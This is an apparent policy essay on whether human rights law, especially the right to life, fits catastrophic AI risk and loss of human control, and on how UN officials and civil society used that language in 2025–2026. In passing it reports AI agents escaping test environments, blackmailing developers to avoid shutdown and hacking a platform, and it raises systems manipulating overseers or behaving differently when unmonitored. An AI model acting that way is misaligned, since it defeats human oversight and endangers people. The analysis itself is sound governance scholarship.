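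The 1 in 1,000 probability is the weak point of the expected-value calculation. Engineers can measure a crack in a dam, but the probability of an AI catastrophe is a judgment on which experts differ widely. With 8 billion lives at stake, a probability of 1 in 1.6 million gives as many expected deaths as the dam, and nobody can tell from the evidence whether a risk is that high or ten times smaller. A government that strictly followed this calculation would have to leave the town unprotected whenever someone described a bad enough disaster, however uncertain its probability.

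The foreseeability test has a different fault. It only separates foreseeable threats from unforeseeable ones, regardless of how many people they would kill. If a threat is foreseeable, 8 billion deaths count for no more than 5,000, and if it isn't, no number of deaths can make up for that. Part of the reason is that rights belong to individuals, which makes it natural to compare people's claims one at a time. Each person in the town faces certain death, while each person elsewhere faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of it. Compared this way, the townspeople have the stronger claim, and they would still have it if the world's population were ten times larger.

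An advocate can reply that a 1 in 1,000 risk is high even for one person. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) gives road traffic as an imperfect example of the risk society tolerates. The United States had about 1.3 road deaths per 10,000 vehicles in 2018, and each person's risk from the imaginary AI project is more than seven times that figure. So a test based only on individual risk still gives the government a reason to act, but it would give the same reason if the project endangered a single village.

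The German judges in the collider case had a better rule than either of these. They required a lower probability when the possible harm was greater, but still demanded a coherent account of how the harm could happen. Sunstein's margin of safety, which he calls an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", would also let a government take precautions against the AI project without claiming to know that the risk was 1 in 1,000.

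The forced choice is also artificial, because most governments can repair a dam and inspect a laboratory in the same year. The townspeople keep their claim even though everyone else has one.

### Loss of control that kills nobody

The right to life does not cover a loss of control that everyone survives, even if the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, with no realistic way to get it back. Under this definition, people could be disempowered even if they were numerous and rich.

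Disempowerment could also happen without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the state and the economy cannot run without them. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, a state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have little reason to respond to what its citizens wanted. The paper calls this disempowerment "relative" if people stay comfortable and "absolute" if they can no longer afford necessities such as land and energy. Absolute disempowerment could eventually kill people, so the right to life would again be at stake.

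Two other articles of the ICCPR look more promising. Article 1 gives all peoples the right of self-determination, which includes freely choosing their political status. Article 25 gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through representatives, and to vote in genuine elections. The table shows how well each would fit a catastrophe in which nobody died.

| Situation | Self-determination (Article 1) | Public affairs (Article 25) |
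|---|---|---|
| An AI system takes over the government and ends elections | Strong | Strong |
| Elections continue, but ministers approve whatever an AI system recommends | Arguable | Arguable |
| Ministers still decide, but the state no longer needs its people and gradually stops listening to them | Weak | Weak |
| A few people use AI to rule everyone else | Strong | Strong |

The second row concerns Article 25. In a 1996 general comment on that article, the Human Rights Committee said that elected representatives must in fact exercise governmental power and answer to the voters for it. An advocate could argue that ministers who cannot understand or refuse an AI system's advice no longer exercise that power. A government would answer that ministers have always relied on experts and can still reject the system's advice. The dispute would depend on whether ministers could do so in practice,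 which an inspector might test by asking when they last rejected its advice.

In the third row, there may be no violation to point to. The votes are free, officials count them honestly, and the winners take office. But politicians no longer have the same reason to pay attention to voters, and neither article guarantees that they will have one.

Article 25 protects citizens against their own state, so the farmer in Kenya cannot use it to claim a say in what the United States allows a company in San Francisco to build. The Committee reads Article 1 as giving states some obligations towards other peoples, which would help the farmer's country. But the Committee does not let individuals complain about breaches of Article 1, because the right belongs to peoples. Neither article treats permanent disempowerment as a different kind of wrong from a five-year dictatorship, although permanence is what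 makes disempowerment an existential risk.

The fourth row shows what a rights claim adds. If ten people controlled the most powerful AI systems, humanity would not have lost control in the usual sense, because humans would still be in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* leaves open how influence is distributed among people, but Article 25 does not, because the right it protects belongs to every citizen. The complaint already has some basis. According to *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper, a small number of people in a few companies are deciding whether to build systems that vastly surpass human abilities.

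*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) uses the "happy slave" to argue that people who lose their freedom can have a complaint even if they are comfortable. Slave owners in the American South argued that food and shelter made up for lost freedom, and hardly anyone now accepts that, however happy some of the slaves may have been. The case is harder when a people votes to hand over control. *The Right to AI* (2025) proposes that everyone affected by AI should help set its objectives and decide which risks are acceptable, and the public might choose a high risk. Self-determination supports letting them choose, but counts against the choice afterwards if they can never reverse it. Most of the people living with the result would also have been born after the vote, which brings back the non-identity problem.

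### Who has the duty

A rights claim must identify who should act, which a risk statement can leave open. Human rights law assigns that duty to the state. For companies, the main text is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm, deal with harm that occurs, and try to prevent harm directly linked to their operations.

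These categories fit AI fairly well. A developer whose model escapes and damages a hospital network has caused the harm. A developer whose model helps a customer make a pathogen has arguably contributed to the harm. A firm that rented out the computers may only be directly linked to it. But as Druzin and colleagues point out, the Guiding Principles create no legal obligation, so each company decides how far to follow them.

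The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights suit catastrophic risk better than the ICCPR does in one respect. Under the Principles, companies that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. Severity includes the number of people affected. Advocates who want scale and permanence to count can therefore cite a human rights text that covers both, although no court enforces it against companies.

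In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, Shany (2025) found that some major AI companies had only very general human rights policies that did not say which rights applied to their products or how. These companies also tended not to offer an independent way to complain. Shany thinks that relying on individual victims to enforce rights is largely ineffective for AI, because many of its harms are spread out and hard to see.

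Human rights law does not address the AI system itself. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) mentions but leaves open whether AI could ever count as a "non-state actor", the term lawyers use for armed groups and companies. The answer matters little before an accident, since the duty to protect life does not depend on the threat being human. The bigger problem comes afterwards because, as *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out, licences, liability and sanctions all depend on the state's ability to compel obedience. If nobody can stop the AI, a finding that the state has violated the right to life is useless even though it is correct.

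An advocate should therefore present the duty as one that states must carry out before a disaster happens. After a lesser disaster, there would still be people to hold responsible. Druzin and colleagues argue that a state would have to investigate and prosecute those behind an AI attack that humanity survived. They also argue that developers who went ahead knowing they could not predict a system's behaviour should bear more responsibility for it.

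Some people worry that talk of rights will lead to rights for AI systems. Alexander and Simon report that Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have all opposed such rights, arguing that they would make a mandatory off-switch harder to justify. Alexander and Simon do not favour rights for current systems. They argue that even if a future system counted as a person under US law, officials could still suspend it and store its state, much as they can quarantine a patient or detain a suspect before trial, though permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Their argument is reasonable for a system that permits suspension, but the human right to life does not depend on that argument.

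### When safety measures restrict rights

Rights also protect things that safety measures can damage, including privacy, free expression and scientific research. People can also claim a right to AI. *Is it time to reconsider our human rights* (Shany, 2025) proposes seven rights, the first of which is access to safe and reliable AI tools. His white paper mentions claims that patients or disabled people might make to AI services, and a "relatively obscure" right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. A poorer country could argue that limits on computing power would keep it poor and so violate its right to development.

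The right to life does not always override other rights. If it did, the police could read everyone's letters to prevent one murder. The UN Human Rights Committee does call life "the supreme right", and states may not suspend it even in an emergency, whereas they may suspend the right to privacy.

Lawyers resolve most of these conflicts with a proportionality test. A restriction must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim. It must also help achieve that aim, do so better than any milder measure would, and bring a benefit that justifies the damage to the right. Bajgar and Horenovsky note that most human rights can be weighed this way. The ban on torture is a rare exception.

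Suppose a government requires AI companies to have staff read every customer's conversations and report anyone who seems to be designing a pathogen.

- **Aim.** Preventing a pandemic is plainly legitimate, and the law is public.
- **Usefulness.** The law would catch some people. Others would download a model and run it on their own computers, but a measure can be useful without being perfect.
- **Milder measures.** This is where the law would probably fail. Software could block dangerous answers and pass only the most suspicious conversations to a human reader.
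- **Balance.** Huge numbers of people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. Reading all of it to find a handful of suspects is a very high price if the software would find most of them.

The test would have improved the measure without defeating it, because a narrower law would have a good chance of passing. Such a law could limit human readers to conversations the software flagged, make companies delete the rest, and require a warrant before the police saw a customer's name.

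The same law would do almost nothing about loss of control, because that danger comes from the AI system, not the customer. To address it, inspectors need to monitor what the system does, including inside the company, and an AI system has no right to privacy. A limit on computing power would also intrude less on private life than reading people's messages. The government would have difficulty at the last step, where it would have to show that an uncertain reduction in risk was worth the possible delay to medicines and research.

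The proportionality test requires a government to justify restricting AI, but it doesn't require anyone to justify building it. Druzin and colleagues try to correct this by applying the test to AI development, and say that no purpose, medical or military, could justify human extinction. That is true of extinction itself, but a government has to decide whether a purpose justifies some chance of extinction, and people often accept small chances of terrible outcomes.

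A more practical reply uses the weaker version of the precautionary principle, which permits states to act under uncertainty but does not oblige them to. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2001 dispute about asbestos, in which the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body allowed governments to rely in good faith on a minority scientific view if it was "qualified and respected". The ruling concerned trade law, but a government could use the same argument to defend a limit on AI while experts disagree.

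### Lives as a limit on the arithmetic

Expected-value reasoning can justify taking a risk of extinction. Suppose a developer can show that building AI faster would save 10 million lives through new medicines, at a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. The expected deaths are 8 million, fewer than the lives saved, so going ahead has the higher expected value. Many people would object that they never gave the developer permission to risk their lives. Rights language expresses that objection well because it treats each life as something nobody may trade away to save more lives elsewhere. Voeneky turned to human rights partly out of concern that cost-benefit reasoning would otherwise dominate the rules for new technology.

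The patients who need the medicines also have a right to life, and delay would kill some of them. The best reply is that a state owes them reasonable efforts to save them, which don't include staking everyone else's life. But states also allow cars and aeroplanes, which kill people who never agreed to the risk. An appeal to rights rules out some gambles with people's lives but doesn't settle which ones. It would also constrain advocates of AI safety, who could no longer leave the people below the dam to drown because a calculation favoured it.

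Bajgar and Horenovsky want to build such limits into AI systems. They propose an international convention that would list negative rights, which protect people from interference, rather than rights to receive something, such as a pension. They would begin with rights that nearly every country already protects, such as life, property and freedom from torture. Courts or a new international agency would decide disputed cases. AI systems would learn to predict those decisions, partly from past judgments, and would drop any plan too likely to violate a right. National courts would hold developers to account. Bajgar and Horenovsky think even authoritarian governments might agree to this, since they don't want AI violating rights in their own countries either.

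Their design combines a threshold with expected value. The system would block any plan whose risk exceeded an "extremely low but non-zero" threshold, because a threshold of zero would stop it from doing anything. Below that level, it would subtract a penalty that grew with the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. So that success at the task could never outweigh a serious violation, they set the penalty at R ÷ p, where R is the most the system can earn from its task. They describe p as the probability with which the system should respect the right, but the formula only works if p is the highest acceptable chance of violating it. If R is 100 points and the acceptable chance is one in a million, the penalty is 100 million points. A plan with a two-in-a-million chance of a violation then loses 200 points on average, which is more than the 100 it could earn.

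Limiting the risk of each plan does not limit the total risk. A system that carried out a million separate plans, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, would have about a 63% chance of killing at least one person. Bajgar and Horenovsky admit that their scheme gives only limited protection against harms that emerge from society as a whole. Gradual disempowerment is one such harm, since every step towards it could respect everyone's rights. They also acknowledge that a capable system would have an incentive to manipulate the judges whose approval it was supposed to predict.

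The proposal also assumes that engineers can make an AI system obey its constraints, which nobody can yet guarantee. It describes what a safe system should refuse to do, but not how to build one. It is still useful at the UN because a short list of things that almost every government already forbids is easier to negotiate than a theory of human values.

### One item on a long list

The most common complaint about rights language is that catastrophic risk gets lost among other harms, and there is some evidence for this. None of Shany's seven rights mentions mass death or loss of control, although one would preserve human oversight of important decisions. Druzin and colleagues similarly criticize the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, the first binding treaty on AI risks, for not specifically addressing existential risk. The convention does require governments to consider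 whether to ban uses of AI that they find incompatible with human rights, which would give an advocate a provision to build on.

But appeals framed in terms of risk can also contain long lists of harms. In its September 2025 press release, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for binding international rules, listed loss of human control last, after engineered pandemics, disinformation, threats to global security and human rights abuses. The campaign may have needed a longer list to get more signatures.

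Others think extinction already gets too much attention. Jecker (2024) criticised the "headline-grabbing nature" of existential risk. The legal scholar Liu objects instead that human rights have a "monopoly" on how people address harm, so wrongs that fit no existing right go unnoticed. Liu proposes using several kinds of protection together. This approach suits loss of control well, since no single article of the ICCPR covers all of it.

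Dilution is the easier problem to avoid. An advocate can cite Article 6, name one danger and ask for one measure, such as independent testing, without mentioning the rest of the human rights agenda. The protection against trading lives for benefits is harder to replace, because anyone who relies only on expected value has to accept the developer's gamble whenever the promised benefits are large enough. If meaning is the only consideration, the right to life is worth adding to warnings about mass deaths, but in warnings about loss of control it is a poor substitute for saying plainly what might happen.

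Analysis of this kind can show that the right to life does not cover a loss of control in which nobody dies, or that two rules rank the dam and the AI project differently, but it can't show how delegates understand a warning. A delegate told that AI threatens the right to life might think of pandemics, or of biased software in hospitals. To find out, a researcher could read different versions of the same warning to different delegates, then ask each one what the danger was and what their government should do about it.

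## How UN officials, states and civil society used this language in 2025 and 2026

In their public statements of 2025 and 2026, UN officials and campaigners tended to warn of extinction and appeal to human rights in the same text without explaining how the two were related. They seldom argued that advanced AI threatens the right to life and that states therefore have a duty to act. These statements are good evidence of who used which words and when, but not of whether the words had the intended effect, because so much else happened in the same months.

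### Türk's change of emphasis

Speaking about corporate power at the UN Forum on Business and Human Rights in Geneva in November 2025, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, described the misuse of AI and the influence of companies as a "clear and present" challenge, according to UN News' *UN rights chief* (2025).

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN News asked Türk what the biggest human rights risks from AI's rapid expansion were. He named inequity, then bias and discrimination. Sharma (2026), in *UN rights chief*, summarised these as the biggest risk, although Türk had not ranked them against anything else. He also said that developers could create a "Frankenstein's monster" that they no longer controlled. But his example was hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar, which spread on social media platforms that their owners could still have changed.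 He seemed to mean companies that don't understand the consequences of what they build, rather than a machine that resists correction.

On 7 September 2026, Türk told the Human Rights Council that he shared the concern of "industry insiders" that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. He said that an AI system that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful" (*HRC 63*, 2026). The warning was a small part of a half-hour speech mostly about wars, repression and poverty.

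Türk wanted the countries that host AI developers, and those that supply them, to agree on red lines. He also called for independent verification and for companies to cooperate much more closely on security. He then said that "we also need to consider" the human rights impacts of AI on employment, democracy and the environment. The "also" suggests that he thought of extinction and human rights as separate subjects. He did connect them by introducing the whole passage as being about threats to "our rights", but he never said which right extinction would violate.

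The phrase "right to life" does not appear in the English transcript. Türk came closest to it when he discussed the war in Ukraine and supported a ban on weapons that can take lives without human involvement.

He mentioned the UN's scientific panel on AI only to welcome its creation, and supported his warning by citing people inside the industry. They know the systems best, but a sceptical delegate could answer that companies benefit from describing their products as immensely powerful. The panel's finding that nobody has a reliable method for controlling highly autonomous AI would have been harder to dismiss.

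Türk did not explain what the risks were, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. A spokeswoman for his office said that failures of powerful AI could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. She pointed to a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face. The disruption she described is serious, but it is a much smaller danger than the existential risk Türk had named.

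### The letter of 14 September

A week later Türk wrote to governments and AI developers with more specific requests, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), a reprint of a UN News article. He asked the countries that host AI developers to make companies report serious incidents, to verify what AI systems can do, and to require human rights due diligence, which means that companies look for possible harm to people's rights and deal with it. He said these few states had "a particular obligation" to make the companies act responsibly, and named China and the United States as the countries at the forefront.

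This time, in UN News's paraphrase, Türk included the right to life among the rights that unchecked AI development threatened, along with the rights to food, privacy, health and security.

| | Danger | Rights or people he named | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, February | Inequity, bias and discrimination | Women, minorities and vulnerable groups | Human rights impact assessments when companies design, release and market AI |
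| Speech, 7 September | Existential risk, including AI that escapes tests or resists shutdown | Effects on work, democracy and the environment, which he raised separately | Red lines, independent verification, closer cooperation on security |
| Letter, 14 September | Existential risks and irreversible change | Life, food, privacy, health and security, and generations to come | Incident reports, checks on what AI can do, human rights due diligence, cooperation between states |

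The letter came closer than the speech to an argument from the right to life, because it combined that right with an obligation on particular states. To connect the two, Türk would have had to say that deaths from advanced AI are reasonably foreseeable, and that Article 6 of the ICCPR therefore requires the United States, for example, to inspect its developers. Neither UN News nor the news agency AFP quoted him as saying so. UN News presented life as the first item in a list that also included food and privacy. A reader could not tell whether he meant deaths from an engineered pandemic, a loss of control, or something more ordinary such as a mistake by hospital software.

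He also used the word "existential" more broadly than researchers who use it for extinction or permanent ruin. In the letter he wrote of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Those researchers would not call a threat to somebody's privacy or job existential. In his broader sense, the word can describe almost anything that AI might make much worse. That makes it easier for people with different worries to support the letter, but governments learn less from it about what they have to prevent.

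Türk conveyed permanence better. He told governments that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change", for later generations as well as for people alive now. He also invoked "the generation now entering adulthood", who will live with the results of decisions in which they have no say. The Declaration on Future Generations does not include them in its definition because they are already alive. But invoking them helps an advocate because nobody doubts that they have rights, and a 19-year-old can also vote, protest and, in some countries, sue.

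Journalists emphasized different parts of the same letter. UN News put "existential risks" in its headline, while AFP used "unprecedented risks". The Greek broadcaster Skai chose a quotation meaning "all human rights are threatened" for the headline of Skai.gr's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). That headline left out Türk's worry about the survival of humanity, though the line beneath it mentioned irreversible change for future generations. Three headlines are a tiny sample, but they show how easily coverage of a message about both human rights and human survival can omit one of them.

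### OHCHR's report on AI, three months earlier

Türk's office, OHCHR, had already worked out much of the legal reasoning that his speech lacked. In July 2025 the UN Human Rights Council adopted the resolution *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025) without a vote. OHCHR produced a report under that resolution on what states must do about AI, published on 18 June 2026.

OHCHR started from a general duty of due diligence in international law, which is much older than AI. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* traces OHCHR's argument from disputes such as the *Corfu Channel* case to a 2025 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights on climate change. OHCHR took an "enhanced" standard from that opinion and applied it to AI. The standard includes forward-looking risk assessment, use of the best available science and independent monitoring.

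Several of its conclusions would help someone who argues that states must deal with catastrophic risk:

- **Foreseeability.** A state is responsible for risks that it knows or ought to know about. It cannot claim surprise if scientists have already documented the risk.
- **Precaution.** Where nobody can adequately assess or reduce the risks of a sensitive use of AI, a state may have to refrain from it altogether.
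- **Borders.** Different countries host different parts of an AI system's supply chain, and states have to cooperate so that no part escapes supervision.
- **Autonomy.** AI agents that interact with one another are harder to understand, which in OHCHR's view demands more care from states, not less.

The second of these is the most valuable. The Human Rights Committee mentioned precaution in General Comment 36 only in connection with the environment, so a government could argue that it had no place in human rights law on AI. The UN's human rights office has now applied precaution to AI. García Salamanca thinks this makes states show that a system is safe before they deploy it, so that people do not have to prove that it has harmed them.

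But OHCHR was thinking about other dangers. García Salamanca's detailed summary and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describe discrimination, mass surveillance, the monitoring of workers, and officials who let software make decisions. Neither mentions extinction, mass death or loss of control. If the report discusses catastrophic risk at all, the topic was not important enough to appear in either summary.

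OHCHR would consider bans mostly in areas where governments themselves use AI. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* lists law enforcement, border management, migration, welfare and the military. A rule that a welfare office must not deploy an unsafe system does not obviously stop a company from training one. In García Salamanca's account, the risks that states cannot claim to be surprised by are those that have already done harm, such as biased algorithms.

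An advocate could still combine the June report with the September speech:

Developers have reported that AI agents broke out of their testing environments, so the states that host those developers know, or ought to know, that control can fail. The due diligence OHCHR has described requires those states to assess the danger before developers release more capable systems.

A government's lawyer would answer that OHCHR never applied its standard to extinction, which is a good point. The lawyer would also say that an agent leaving a test environment is not evidence of mass death. This objection is weaker, because the advocate is asking only for an assessment, and an escape from a test is a sensible reason to make one.

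The report does not discuss loss of control. OHCHR's lawyers may have written about the harms with the most evidence. They published the report before the Hugging Face incident in July, so the omission does not show that they considered the subject and rejected it. Türk's letter in September asked for human rights due diligence, which suggests that the office is starting to use its existing tools for the new danger.

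### A crowded September

The dates do not fit well with an account of that month in which the human rights chief spoke and others followed.

On 8 September, the day after Türk's speech, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A colleague who stayed at the company publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed outside evaluation of AI models, more coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him.

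The companies expressed their support before Türk sent his letter on the 14th, so they were replying to Amodei rather than to the UN. If anything, Türk was responding to the companies. He welcomed Amodei's proposal and added that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient".

On 29 September more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling "frontier AI", according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda, a press freedom group in Nigeria, joined the call along with other members of IFEX, an international network that defends free expression. Advocates of AI safety have often lacked allies like these. The statement, which appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global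 Moratorium* (2026), describes work on digital rights, labour, racial justice and the environment.

Part of the statement resembles Türk's letter. He had written that no company should decide by itself "which risks the world must accept", and the signatories wrote that a few private companies could not be allowed to determine "what level of danger the public should accept". They may have taken the idea from him. But they opened by saying that developers at some of the largest AI companies now accepted the need to slow down, which they called a significant admission, and this suggests that the admission prompted them more than the letter did.

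One set of events could explain both the letter and the moratorium call. The July incident and the warnings from inside the companies gave everybody a reason to speak at the same time, whatever vocabulary they preferred. Türk had a further reason, since the speech was his first to the Council after he had secured another four years in office, and an official who doesn't need to win over governments for a while can be blunter. Showing that his language made a difference would require evidence such as early drafts of the moratorium statement, or signatories who said that the letter had changed their minds.

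### What the moratorium's supporters combined

The signatories used both vocabularies to argue for the same measure. They noted that experts see advanced AI as a possible existential threat, then added that AI was "meanwhile" enabling fraud, surveillance, weapons and the loss of entry-level jobs. They did not claim that one danger was a form of the other.

The signatories' conditions for lifting the moratorium also combine safety and human rights. Independent assessors would have to check advanced models against agreed standards for safety and human rights, and certification would require working methods of containment and shutdown. Governments would have to ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it. Companies would have to disclose failed tests and what they spend on safety, and carry out human rights and environmental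 due diligence, with criminal liability for executives. The signatories also wanted strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

This approach allows both a labour union and a biosecurity expert to sign, but it makes the proposal very broad. The signatories defined frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause "severe or widespread harm", and a model that was good only at fraud might meet that definition. A government that feared loss of control but did not want criminal liability for executives would have to reject part of the package or ask for a narrower one.

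They also asked for a halt, which the right to life supports less clearly than it supports inspections. They based this demand on the companies' admissions and on a comparison with medicines, aviation and weapons, which governments regulate much more strictly than AI. Türk had used the comparison with medicines in February when discussing bias. It applies to both bias and catastrophic risk, because regulators test a drug before it goes on sale without first having to prove that it will kill people.

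The next day, the Business and Human Rights Centre published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*.

### Red lines and the Elders

The Global Call for AI Red Lines had brought extinction and human rights together a year before. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people backed it and wanted binding international limits by 2026. Türk was still asking countries to agree on limits when he addressed the Council in September 2026.

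The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists "systematic human rights violations" as one of AI's risks, alongside engineered pandemics. Under the right-to-life argument, states must prevent such a pandemic because allowing it would violate the right to life. Listing violations as a separate risk therefore gave the campaign no legal duty to cite.

Its examples of possible red lines, as reported by CoinGeek, include social scoring, mass surveillance, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack computer systems. Hardly any government wants such agents released, but some want mass surveillance and could reject the whole list because of it. Advocates who care most about loss of control have to decide whether the support of human rights groups is worth that risk.

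Some rights groups changed the warning when they repeated it. The Human Rights Research Center told its readers that the signatories feared AI could become a tool for violating human rights on a massive scale. It described governments or companies using AI for surveillance, manipulation or lethal force, and also mentioned irreversible threats to security. In the original text, the signatories also warned that people will find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control of AI at all. Describing AI only as a tool makes restraining its user the obvious remedy and leaves out the possibility that nobody is in control.

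Similarly, CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview with a supporter of the campaign, has "catastrophic misuse" in its full title, although the introduction mentions human control. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect organisations that spend most of their time identifying abusers to emphasise misuse over loss of control, which has no abuser in the usual sense.

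The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, kept catastrophic risk and human rights further apart. In a declaration calling on governments to manage AI as a public good, they named three urgent areas. They put "catastrophic" biological, chemical and nuclear risks under peace and security, although the deaths of millions of people would also violate their human rights. They put surveillance, discrimination and the erosion of civil liberties under the rule of law and human rights, and data centres' use of electricity and water under the environment.

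In an earlier statement, The Elders called the pace of AI development without proper global regulation an "existential threat to humanity". They looked to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the agency that inspects nuclear sites for a remedy, and cited human rights treaties as limits on how people use AI. This division of labour is sensible because an inspectorate needs technical powers that no human rights body has, and human rights law can stop the inspectors, or the governments that send them, from abusing those powers.

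### Groups that put present harms first

Other organisations have objected to the whole subject of existential risk. In February 2025, shortly before a summit on AI in Paris, a coalition that included Amnesty International and the French Ligue des droits de l'Homme published *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025) in Le Monde. The coalition called potential future existential risks "a distraction" and asked for human rights and environmental justice to be at the centre of regulation. Researchers have run experiments on whether warnings about existential risk distract people, but the coalition was making a political judgment about what governments would do with their limited time.

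Civil society participants, including the AI Now Institute, had made the same complaint at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. They acknowledged that fears about frontier models might have prompted the meeting, but they wanted regulation of well-established harms, such as those from software that sets workers' pay or decides who receives benefits.

The 2025 article and the moratorium call of September 2026 would show that the human rights movement changed its mind only if the same organisations had signed both. Amnesty's public record in between is more consistent than a change of mind would suggest. It supported a statement on children's rights before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. It also joined more than 200 organisations and individuals in Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, a protest against armies that use AI for "rubber-stamping killing at unprecedented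 speed and scale". That protest concerns people dying in present wars, at the hands of armies under human command.

The children's statement was typical of much of the lobbying around the Dialogue. More than 50 organisations and experts asked governments for ten measures to make AI safe for children, according to Save the Children. People can support these measures without believing in superintelligence. Parents can see the harm, and every UN member except the United States has ratified the children's rights convention. Advocates of AI safety have to compete with requests like this one for delegates' time.

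Other groups focused on who would take part. ARTICLE 19 (2025), which campaigns for free expression, asked for human rights experts on the UN's scientific panel and a role for OHCHR in both new forums. After the Dialogue, five civil society coalitions used Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) to call for "rights-based" governance. *Governing AI Together* (2026), also from Global Network Initiative, describes a day-long meeting of 180 people at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 8 July, where OHCHR and the consultancy BSR began a project to build human rights due diligence into the design of AI products.

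The *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) may be the most promising document for an advocate, because it avoids the argument about extinction but makes almost exactly the same requests as people who fear loss of control. IHRB asked for minimum safeguards that would require companies with high-risk AI systems to disclose risks before deployment, accept independent audits, and let testers try to make their systems misbehave. It also wanted countries to align their rules on reporting incidents.

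People who agree that AI systems should be audited may still disagree about what the audits should look for. Checking a recruitment system for bias means comparing how it treats different applicants, while an auditor worried about loss of control has to find out whether a model behaves differently when there is no sign that it is being monitored. If the rules require only "an audit", a company could comply by passing a bias audit alone. The advocate can support IHRB's proposal, but should get tests for dangerous capabilities and resistance to shutdown written into it.

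### Governments

Türk was an awkward messenger for the governments he most needed to reach. The Nightly reported that he won his second term in July 2026 despite opposition from the United States and Russia, so his appeal to Washington came from an official it had tried to keep out of office. Neither country was reacting to his warning about extinction, because he gave that speech two months later.

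In the September speech he also criticised deaths in American immigration custody, Russia's war in Ukraine, and China's policies in Xinjiang and Tibet. A week later he asked the United States and China to align their approaches to AI. His job is to criticise abuses, even if that makes governments less receptive to him on AI. But those governments may associate an advocate who adopts his language with his other criticisms. The UN's scientific panel does not comment on prisons or wars, so it is a safer source to quote to an American or Chinese diplomat.

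Türk's speech may have been better received by developing countries. Raja (2026), in *UN*, reported it for the Third World Network, a group that campaigns on development, and put the existential threat in the headline. The article then quoted his complaint that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI, followed by his remarks on tariffs, debt and the concentration of wealth. This presents the danger as part of an older grievance about who makes decisions for the rest of the world. That could attract some of the countries that take little part in discussions of AI governance, but it could equally convince American officials that the warning is an attack on their companies.

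China's account of Xi Jinping's meeting with Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026 said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This phrase is closer to the concern about loss of control than anything in the Declaration on Future Generations, and it does not depend on anybody having a right. But it does not specify which humans should be in control, so a government that used AI to watch and silence its critics would still meet the standard. Advocates who mainly fear a system that nobody can stop could still usefully quote the phrase to Chinese officials. A human rights group would want to add that the people in control must answer to everyone else.

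Governments commit themselves to less in their own speeches than in the texts they adopt together. The Council adopted its July 2025 resolution without a vote, but its members mainly asked for more study, which is easy to agree on. Türk's warning opened the 63rd session but did not commit any of the 47 members. A resolution that described loss of control as a threat to the right to life would be much stronger evidence of commitment, especially if a government had tried and failed to remove that sentence.

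In the most recent large vote on AI governance, in November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, in which all member states discuss economic and development questions, divided 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The dispute was about procedure and which forum should handle the subject, so the result does not show which states support or oppose human rights language. A government that favoured strict limits on dangerous AI could have voted no because it preferred another forum, and another could have voted yes because it expected the process to achieve nothing.

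States that voted no or abstained outnumbered those in favour by 104 to 79, which shows how sensitive the choice of venue has become. An advocate who brings a proposal on loss of control to New York should find out which governments are fighting over the venue before working on the wording. Otherwise delegates may see even a carefully written paragraph as support for one side.

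## What earlier campaigns gained by changing their language

Specialists used to discuss nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and climate change in terms of strategy or technology. Campaigners got much of the UN to discuss the harm to people instead, an approach AI advocates are now considering. It won the campaigners large majorities, but the most powerful states mostly stayed out or voted no.

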